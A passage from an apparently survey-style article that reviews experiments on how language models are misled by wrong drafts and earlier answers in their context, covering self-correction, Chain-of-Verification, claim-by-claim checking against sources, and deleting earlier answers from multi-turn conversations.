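| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Redux | 58.9 | 22.7 | 50.8 |
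| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.3 | 32.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 |

In mathematics, the label recovered most of the accuracy that Nemotron-32B had lost and part of what Qwen3-32B had lost. It had no effect on gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on AIME 2024, and gpt-oss-120b did worse with the label than without it on all four mathematics sets. The labelled prompt still told the models to go through the draft step by step, an instruction that had already proved harmful to the gpt-oss models.

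Five of the six models tested beat their clean-slate scores on MMLU-Redux. Cheng and colleagues link this to the test depending more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the questions are multiple-choice, so learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. But the science questions in GPQA are also multiple-choice, and no model beat its clean-slate score there.

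Models also resist correct feedback on their own answers. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models retried each wrong answer up to ten times, with all earlier attempts and feedback in view. The feedback was either a bare statement that the answer was wrong or a detailed explanation from a model that had the correct answer. After ten attempts at AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% accuracy with the bare statement and 73% with the explanations. All models, including Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

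On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out. With four options, crossing off each rejected one guarantees the right answer by the fourth attempt.

Labelling a draft as wrong makes the model less likely to repeat it exactly. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models of seven to eight billion parameters. When a model's previous wrong answer was in the context, adding feedback cut how often it repeated that answer from 62.8% to 35.9%. On the coding tasks, this feedback included the output of failed tests.

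An experiment on very small models suggests why labeling a draft as wrong is not enough. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested the effect of including a failed command to a program, followed by its error message, in a model's record of its work. Adding this record raised the probability of the failed command, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the effect came from having the command's text in the context. An instruction not to repeat the command did not help. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, and Gumaan planted the failures. In larger models, the error message may do more to counteract the influence of the command's text.

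### When the model rejects the draft itself

Cheng and colleagues also looked at what happened after a model recognized on its own that a draft was wrong. They took the answers to prompts containing one wrong draft and a plain instruction to check it, and kept only those in which the model had judged the draft incorrect.

The Nemotron models did well on this subset. Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% with no draft, and Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8%. But gpt-oss-20b did worse with the draft in view, even when it recognised that the draft was wrong. It scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% with no draft, and 25.0% on the science questions, compared with 44.8%. Scores for gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen3 models went up on some tasks and down on others.

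The gains are hard to interpret because the analysis selects favourable cases. A model that works out the right answer can easily see that the draft's answer is different, so it will reject the draft more often in the attempts where it is succeeding anyway. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and rejects the draft in all of those attempts but in only half of the others. Two thirds of the attempts in which it rejects the draft will then be right, so accuracy will appear to rise from 50% to 67% even though the draft contributed nothing.

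The selection also discards many failures. On MMLU-Redux, only 293 of the 569 questions remained for Nemotron-32B, presumably because it never rejected the draft on the others. This biases the sample towards success, so the Nemotron gains are weak evidence that a model can benefit from a wrong draft. The losses of gpt-oss-20b are more convincing because they appeared despite this bias.

### Revising or filtering the draft

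If the wrong text does the harm, the model could clean it up before using it. Cheng and colleagues tried two procedures. In the first, the model revises the draft, then solves the problem in a new call with the revised version in view. In the second, the model writes a general plan for the problem without seeing the draft. In another call, it uses this plan to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps, and in a final call it solves the problem with only those steps in view.

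The fair comparison for both procedures is an untouched draft with no instruction to check it, because neither procedure's final call included that instruction.

| Right answers (%) | No draft | Untouched wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
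| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Both procedures beat the untouched draft in every row. Revision was effective in mathematics but left every model well below its clean-slate score on the science questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this weakness to drag during the revision, since the wrong draft is still in the model's context as it rewrites. Filtering came close to the clean-slate score on the science questions or slightly exceeded it, probably because the plan came from a context without the error.

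Neither revision nor filtering was reliably better than throwing the draft away. Where they scored higher, the extra model calls may be the reason, since revision takes two calls and filtering takes three, while answering without the draft takes one.

### Repeated refinement and majority voting

Many systems ask a model to improve its answer over several rounds, with the previous answer in view each time. Cheng and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, starting from an answer it had written from scratch, whether right or wrong. Accuracy fell gradually over the rounds, whereas a majority vote over independent answers became steadily more accurate as answers were added.

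The model's other results predict this decline. On AIME 2024, it ended with a wrong answer after 26.9% of correct drafts (its corruption rate) and with the right answer after 17.5% of wrong drafts (its correction rate). At those rates, repeated review would move accuracy from a clean-slate 51.9% towards 17.5/(17.5 + 26.9), or 39%. The same calculation gives a limit below the clean-slate score on the other three mathematics sets. The rates come from other models' drafts, so they are only a rough guide to how the model treats its own.

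Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared refinement over three, six or nine steps with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, using five open models and three sets of questions. Refinement scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six steps on AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.0% by refinement and 46.7% by voting, though another table in the same paper lists no refinement score above 50.0% for that set-up.

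The length limit probably explains much of the disagreement. Sharma and Chopra allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while Cheng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b up to 32,768. Reasoning models often need far more than 4,096 tokens for a competition problem, as Qwen3-8B did on AIME 2025. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens is wasted, but a refining model can continue from where the last step stopped. Sharma and Chopra also took a vote over all the refinement steps, so a model that went wrong at the last step could still get the right final answer.

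Cheng and colleagues found that refinement was generally more accurate when some of the drafts were correct, although models could still struggle when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones. *Learning to Refine* (2025) had models write four solutions independently and then refine them into one. This beat a single attempt for every model, but its advantage over a majority vote on the same four solutions depended on model size.

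Reliable feedback also helps. The method of Chen, Xu and colleagues shows the model its last answer with a grader's verdict, and clears this memory every five attempts so that the model doesn't get stuck on one approach. Over 24 graded attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of the problems with this method and 77.4% with independent sampling, while Olmo-3-7B solved 84.5% and 78.2%. The method used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation as independent sampling, and it needs a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

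### A model trained to start over

Cheng and colleagues also retrained gpt-oss-20b to abandon a draft once it had found an error. They built 40,000 examples in which the model rejects a wrong draft and then solves the problem as if it had never seen one, and 40,000 in which it accepts a right draft and reuses its answer. With one wrong draft in view, the model scored 40.6% on AIME 2024, up from 17.5% before retraining. Its scores on the other three mathematics sets rose by 2 to 7 points.

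With a correct draft in view, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, and its scores on the other sets fell by similar amounts. Averaged over the four sets, retraining raised the score by 9 points when the draft was wrong and lowered it by 25 when the draft was right. At those rates, retraining raises overall accuracy only if fewer than about 27% of the drafts are right.

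## Checking each claim in a separate context

A model that discards a draft also loses whatever the draft got right, as gpt-oss-20b did after Cheng and colleagues trained it to start over. Factored verification tries to keep the true parts by splitting an answer into separate claims, having a model check each one without seeing the answer, and using the results to correct the answer. Models often reject their own false claims in a new session, as GPT-4 did in the snowball experiments, and the method relies on this.

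### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known version comes from Meta. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, write questions that test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and revise the draft using its answers.

Their main example is a question that ChatGPT got wrong. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The second step turns each name into a question, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" With the list left out of the prompt, the model answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Queens is part of New York City, so the model keeps Trump in the final list and drops the other two.

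The four variants differ mainly in what the model can see when it answers the questions:

| Variant | In view when writing the questions | In view when answering them | In view when revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Draft | Draft and the other questions | Draft, questions and answers |
| Two-step | Draft | All the questions, no draft | Draft, questions and answers |
| Factored | Draft | One question only | Draft, questions and answers |
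| Factor-and-revise | Draft | One question only | Draft, questions, answers and a verdict on each fact |

In the last variant, an extra call compares each fact in the draft with the answer to its question and marks it as consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model without chat training. They gave it a few worked examples in each prompt but no documents to consult. The test set had 56 list questions like the one about politicians, 55 harder ones based on Wikipedia categories (Mexican animated horror films, for instance), 418 factual questions with several correct answers each, and requests for short biographies. They scored the factual questions by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives. They scored the biographies by the percentage of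 stated facts that an automatic fact-checker could support.

| Score (%) | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people, correct names | 17 | 29 | 36 | 32 | – |
| Category lists, correct items | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 | – |
| Factual questions, F1 | 39 | 46 | – | 48 | – |
| Biographies, supported facts | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every variant beat the draft. Llama 2 70B Chat, a newer chat-trained model, scored below Llama 65B's drafts on all four tasks, and telling it to think step by step did not help. On biographies, the best variant also beat ChatGPT (58.7%) and the search-based service Perplexity (61.6%), although Perplexity did better on the rarest facts.

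### What happens to the true claims

On the lists of people, the two-step variant cut the average number of false names per question by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68. It also cut the number of true names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. It usually didn't replace the names it removed.

The loss may be due to errors in the individual checks, since Llama answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. A wrong birthplace removes someone born in New York from the list, but it rarely keeps someone born elsewhere on it, because the wrong answer is seldom New York. The main effect of these errors is therefore to remove correct names, and a 30% error rate would remove up to 30% of them.

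The biographies lost less correct material. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share supported gives roughly 9.3 true and 7.3 false facts per draft, compared with 8.8 true and 3.5 false after factor-and-revise. On the factual questions, the model gave 46% of the right answers after revision, up from 38% in its drafts, so it must have added some that the drafts lacked.

### What hiding the draft adds

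In the joint variant, the model can still see the draft when it answers the questions, so the gain shows how much asking questions helps without hiding the draft. On the lists of people, this variant gained 12 points. Hiding the draft added seven more in the two-step variant, for a total of 19, but only three more in the factored variant. On the other tasks, hiding the draft added six or seven points for the category lists, two for the factual questions and three for the biographies.

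Hiding the draft helped on every task, which supports the idea that a visible draft leads the model to repeat its errors. But the list experiments were small. Across the 56 questions about people, the joint variant listed about 23 true and 55 false names, the two-step variant 21 and 38, and the factored variant 21 and 44. The published counts for the category lists also contain an error, because the two-step variant's 0.50 true and 0.52 false items per question would make 49% correct, not 21%. There is little evidence that answering each question in its own context works better than answering them all together, since each approach did better on one set of lists.

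The largest gain on biographies came from the extra comparison step, which added 7.7 points. Without it, the final prompt contains the model's original passage and the verification questions and answers, which the prompt attributes to "another source". The model then has to detect any conflict while rewriting the passage. The gain from a separate comparison suggests that the model often kept a false claim even when the prompt included an answer that contradicted it. Hiding the draft during the check is therefore of limited use if the model sees it again when revising.

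### Questions that carry the claim with them

A badly worded question can repeat the draft's false claim to a checker that can't see the draft. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the error, which the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" avoids. On the category lists, the factored variant scored 22% with open questions, 19% with yes/no questions written by the model and 16% with yes/no questions built from a fixed template. In the joint variant, open questions and the model's own yes/no questions both scored 15%, perhaps because the claim was already in the context.

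Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question stated. It gave the right birth date for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, 29 July 1957, when asked for it, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. An open question also makes accidental agreement less likely, because a model that is guessing has an even chance of saying yes but will rarely guess the same wrong date twice. If the model knows the fact, its answer to an open question also provides the correction.

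Open questions can still carry a false assumption. Suppose a draft falsely claims that Senator Willis Smith attended Dartmouth. Asked "When did Smith graduate from Dartmouth?", the checker may make up a year. Software can reduce this risk by asking several different questions about the same fact. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) use nine kinds of question, including rephrasings and questions about what the claim would imply, but they use them to train a model to check itself.

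A question can also test the wrong fact. To illustrate the comparison step, Dhuliawala and colleagues imagine a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and they say the model should detect an inconsistency. But Texas was independent for nine years before the annexation, so both dates are right, and a model that followed this example would delete a true statement.

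Questions based on the draft can't reveal what the draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) addresses this problem in medical notes written by AI. One model lists the facts in the consultation transcript without seeing the note, and a model from a different family then checks the note against the list. Before each call that builds or audits the list, the software searches the prompt for passages from the notes and stops if it finds any. This procedure needs a transcript or another source to build the list from.

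### Checking summaries against their sources

A checker that has the source text does not need to know the facts itself. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) apply this idea to summaries. A model splits a summary into claims, checks each one against the source, and then revises the summary using its criticisms of the unsupported claims.

They first measured how well the checks detect errors, using 4,000 items from a benchmark in which some summaries contain a subtle false statement. ChatGPT classified 71.2% of the items correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. Both versions used the same model and the same source, so the result is fairly direct evidence that separating the checks helps. GPT-4 scored 76.2% with separate checks and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a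 difference that could be due to chance.

They then had four models answer 200 research questions by summarising eight abstracts for each. To save computation, they treated each sentence as a claim and gave the checker only the abstracts that the sentence cited.

| Unsupported claims reported per summary | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.74 |
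| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.86 |

When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in the summary as a whole and then revised it, the number of reported errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13. The number fell in the other test, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the tests started from different counts.

The table probably overstates the reductions, because the same kind of check both guided the revision and counted the remaining errors. A revision can pass the check without making the summary more accurate. George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so some revisions must have changed accurate sentences.

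Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how the claims fit together. Some of the summaries implied a link between two independent findings. A checker can catch this if one sentence states the link. If the summary only suggests it by placing two accurate sentences side by side, each sentence passes its check and the error is missed.

Financial answers have a similar problem. In one example from *When Self-Verification Hurts*, by Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), a draft swaps the categories of two figures from a company report. A checker that looks for the figures in the report finds both and approves the answer. It can catch the error only if the question is about what each figure measures.

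### Whether the advantage holds in newer models

Guo and colleagues ran one of the most useful recent tests of Chain-of-Verification. They used three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on three sets of questions about company finances. The model answered the verification questions from the supplied documents without seeing its draft, and then revised the draft. They scored each answer against a list of facts that it should contain, which gives a correction rate for the facts that were missing or wrong and a corruption rate for those that were right:

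| Method | Corrected (%) | Corrupted (%) | Calls after the draft | Tokens after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of the whole answer | 8.1 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 3,417 |
| Majority of three reviews | 9.8 | 5.5 | 3.00 | 10,467 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7 | 4.8 | 4.00 | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8 | 2.4 | 3.58 | 8,240 |
| CAR | 14.6 | 2.1 | 1.54 | 5,343 |

Chain-of-Verification corrected more errors than a single review and introduced fewer. By the break-even rule, its average rates produce a net gain if fewer than about 71% of the facts are initially correct, compared with a threshold of 55% for the single review. It also scored higher in all nine pairings of model and question set.

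The majority of three reviews is a fairer comparison because it used nearly as many tokens as Chain-of-Verification. Chain-of-Verification scored higher in six pairings, lower in two and the same in one, and it never won by more than about a point. So some of its advantage over a single review may come from the extra computation.

RARR, an older method, beat Chain-of-Verification in all nine pairings at lower cost. RARR checks the draft's claims against the documents but limits how much of the draft the model may change. Guo and colleagues' method, CAR, also limits edits. When they removed that limit for one model, its score on a set of 135 questions fell from 35.6% to 27.4%, below the 31.1% that the unrevised drafts scored. Restricting the final revision may therefore matter at least as much as hiding the draft from the checker.

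In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models without giving them any source text. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B stated chemical facts, wrote questions about their own claims, answered the questions independently and then revised the claims. The share of wrong molecular formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%. Errors about crystal structure rose from 5.8% to 6.0%, and errors about the energy needed to form a compound fell from 31.3% to 29.5%.

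Checking formulas against chemical databases, and giving the model the correct value when a check failed, cut the error rate from 22% to 4%. This suggests that the models mostly lacked the facts. They made no formula errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recent ones. When Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers about a compound that a model had never learned, the answers disagreed and none was right. Checking a claim in a separate context may expose such an error but can't correct it, and if the model has learned something false, the check may confirm it.

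The averages are not very informative about GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, because it got only 1% of its formulas wrong and had almost nothing to correct. Most of the formula errors came from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a checker can help even when it has the same weights as the model that made the claim. The checker has a narrower task, can work in a separate context, and can look up evidence about a particular claim. Of these, only the evidence can supply a fact that the model lacks.

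Splitting an answer into claims also suits a biography, whose facts a model can check in any order, better than a mathematical argument, where each step depends on the steps before it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested Chain-of-Verification on reasoning problems with eight open models. A method that went back to the first faulty step and continued from there did better than Chain-of-Verification for every model except the smallest.

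None of these three experiments isolates the effect of hiding the draft, because the methods they compare also differ in other ways. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the draft from the checker, arguing that a checker with access to the draft tends to reproduce its errors. But they also retrained the model, so their large gains don't show how much hiding the draft contributed. The cleanest evidence for its effect still comes from the 2023 experiments with Llama 65B.

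### The cost of checking claim by claim

For a draft with n verification questions, the joint variant takes three calls to the model, including the one that writes the draft, and the two-step variant takes four. The factored variant takes n + 3 and factor-and-revise takes 2n + 3. Llama's biographies contained about 17 facts each, so one question per fact would require about 20 calls for the factored variant and 37 for factor-and-revise. Software can run the separate checks at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

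Mistaken deletions also grow with the number of claims. *Phantom Merge* (2026) tested checkers on shopping assistants that attach details to the wrong product. The language-model checkers caught 59% to 79% of the false claims but also rejected 11% to 21% of the correct ones. Of these checkers, the one that caught the most false claims also rejected the most correct ones. At those rates, a text with 20 correct claims would lose about two to four.

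One way to limit both problems is to check only the answers likely to benefit. CAR estimates how much of a draft is wrong, then applies a form of the break-even rule. It leaves the draft alone if a repair would probably do more harm than good. CAR sent 54% of drafts for repair and used less than half as many tokens as Chain-of-Verification. To set the threshold for repair, Guo and colleagues needed between 910 and 6,251 questions with known answers for each question set.

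## Removing the model's earlier answers from the conversation

Context pruning means deleting part of a conversation before the model continues. Software can use it to remove the model's earlier answers permanently, whereas Chain-of-Verification hides a draft from the model only while the model checks the draft's claims.

The simplest methods each have a drawback. The software can keep only the most recent turns, which removes old claims but leaves the latest one, often the one in dispute. It can keep the user's messages and drop all the model's answers, but this removes the model's true claims too. It can also replace each answer with a short summary, though the summary may restate the false claim. If the user starts a new session instead, everything the user has said is lost along with the model's answers.

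### Mistakes in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

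They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Even a small, constant error rate adds up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. But the models also got worse at individual steps as the runs went on.

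The conversation's growing length could explain this, as could the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format, and varied the share that were wrong. If all the earlier replies are right, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 comes from length. Length stays the same as the share of wrong replies increases, so any further loss comes from the errors.

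Longer conversations and earlier errors both lowered accuracy, but increasing model size helped only with length. When the history contained no errors, larger models stayed more accurate, and three very large ones, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell even in these models as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains mistakes attributed to it. They scored each reply by whether it updated the previous total correctly, so models weren't penalised for inheriting a wrong total. It isn't clear how this measure treats a model that abandons a wrong total and works out the right one.

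The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning traces did not refer to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or that deleting the traces from earlier turns, as their software did, had helped. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not protect the Gemma models, but in that test the old reasoning stayed in the context.

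These results are more encouraging than those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often did worse when they could see a wrong draft. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can recompute a running total simply by adding the numbers in the user's messages, and Sinha and colleagues did not prompt it to work through the wrong replies.

Asking the models in each turn to verify the last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum worked less well. These checks helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the check.

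A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with shorter windows. The method suits this task because each answer depends only on the latest total and the new word. In most conversations, later turns also depend on things said much earlier, such as a budget or a definition, which a sliding window eventually deletes.

Even on this task, the window prevents new errors without correcting old ones. Once the earlier words are gone, the model can't recompute the sum, so a mistake in the latest total carries through to the end. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that such errors can persist even when nothing has been deleted. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, numbered records for 8,000 steps without a counting error. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs,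 the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps, although the wrong replies were still in the context.

### One request spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied requests that users reveal a little at a time. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give an answer of three hours, but the correct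 answer is five.

Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. The models kept 95% of their original score when a single message listed all the pieces, so splitting the instructions had not made them much harder to understand. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction also more than doubled.

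Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those first answers. This seems to happen only in tasks where new information changes the whole answer. Neither of the two models they tested on translation got appreciably worse when given a document two sentences at a time.

They then tried having the user restate information, on four of the six tasks:

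| Average score (%) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message restates all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

A final restatement recovered about half of the loss. Restating everything in every message recovered 31% of it for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because the last message in both contains every piece of the instruction. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 18 points and GPT-4o's by 14. The true effect may be larger, because the software ended a conversation as soon as the model answered correctly, so the models with an earlier conversation had already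 had several attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat.

A new chat removes the user's piecemeal messages as well as the model's answers, so this comparison doesn't show which of them made the model do worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the answers alone in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations of the same kind, replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Their five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, both from 2026, which still did worse when the instruction came in pieces.

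Of the 1,924 conversations they scored as right or wrong, 595 ended in a wrong answer and 1,329 in a right one. Removing the earlier answers corrected 303 of the wrong ones (51%) but made 195 of the right ones wrong (15%), raising accuracy from 69% to 75%. By the break-even rule, removal at these rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 78% of the original answers are right.

The effect varied widely by task and model. Removal raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program contains work worth keeping. Four of the models gained on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points. The gains did not come from shortening the conversation. On a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by an average of 6.9 points when a single word replaced each answer and by 6.8 points when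 that word was repeated to match the original answer's length.

If some answers help and others harm, it would be best to delete only the harmful ones. Li and colleagues replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. They scored 157 of these as right or wrong, and in 76 of them at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. They tried about six replacements per conversation, though, so some of these successes may be due to chance. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. An answer's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether removing it would help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes estimating which of the model's interpretations were wrong and repairing only those.

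### Real conversations

People don't usually split a single request into carefully separated pieces. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten exchanges long. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2) answered each user message from the second exchange onward, once with the full conversation and once with the earlier answers removed. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better and which stayed more on topic, or declared a tie.

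| Kept besides the current message | Models that stayed comparably on topic | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "comparable" was lenient. A reduced version qualified even if it won significantly less often than the full conversation, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than ten points. Summaries did best, often beating the full conversation, and made the models' answers about 25% shorter.

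The harm from deleting the model's earlier answers depends on what the user asks next. A user turn is self-contained if the model can answer it from the user's messages alone, and referential if it depends on something the model said or did. "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film" is self-contained, even in the middle of a conversation. "The second one is not working" is referential when the user has just received a list of references.

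GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as needing no earlier text. The share of self-contained turns is at least this high, because a model can also answer some follow-ups using only the user's earlier messages. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and the model could often act on this by starting the task afresh. The remaining 33.1% referred to the earlier conversation without giving concrete feedback. Removing the model's earlier answers made little difference on new requests. On follow-ups, responses written without those answers won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

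Most of this experiment doesn't test whether a model sticks to its own claims, because the earlier answers came from the chatbots in the original conversations. When Huang and colleagues gave the models their own earlier answers, the DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b did better with those answers removed. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full conversation.

GPT-5, the judge, read the full conversation before comparing the answers, so an answer that repeated an earlier false claim could look consistent. When GPT-5 saw only the user's messages, answers generated from just those messages often did about as well as answers generated from the full conversation, which suggests that the main comparison favoured keeping everything. One of the researchers reviewed 80 verdicts and agreed with 74 of them on quality. But GPT-5 had no list of correct facts, so the answers it preferred weren't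 necessarily true.

Their mathematics test avoids this problem because the correct answers are known. They used 103 of the divided problems from Laban and colleagues to compare accuracy with and without the model's earlier answers in the conversation. Removing the earlier answers recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the failures where those answers were kept, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it, or had repeated a faulty argument until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

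It is hard to predict when deletion will help. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would answer better with its earlier answers kept in the conversation, and found only a weak relationship between the features of a conversation and the judge's preference. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives one reason to keep the answers in some cases. A good answer may restate a safety or compliance condition that the user mentioned only in passing, which helps the model follow it later.

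### Misread requests and false facts

Much of this evidence concerns misreadings of a request, not false claims about the world. In the snowball problem, three hours is a reasonable answer until the user mentions melting. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses that Laban and colleagues measured to mismatches between what users mean and how models interpret it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives a similar account, in which each answer records how the model understood the task at the time and can mislead the model once the user adds information.

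Deletion works better for misreadings than for false factual claims. Once the user has explained everything, removing the model's old answers may be enough, because the user's messages contain the necessary information. The same is true of a running total if the words are still in the conversation. But the user's messages don't contain the truth about a senator's education, so deleting a false claim about it helps only if the model can supply the correct fact itself. The 51% correction rate that Li and colleagues found is therefore likely too high an estimate for factual claims.

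A better test would hold the request constant. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a test of this kind. The user first gives the whole problem. Next comes a planted turn, written as if by the model, that presents a wrong number as the answer it has checked. The user then asks for the final answer. If the model repeats the wrong number, missing information can't be the cause.

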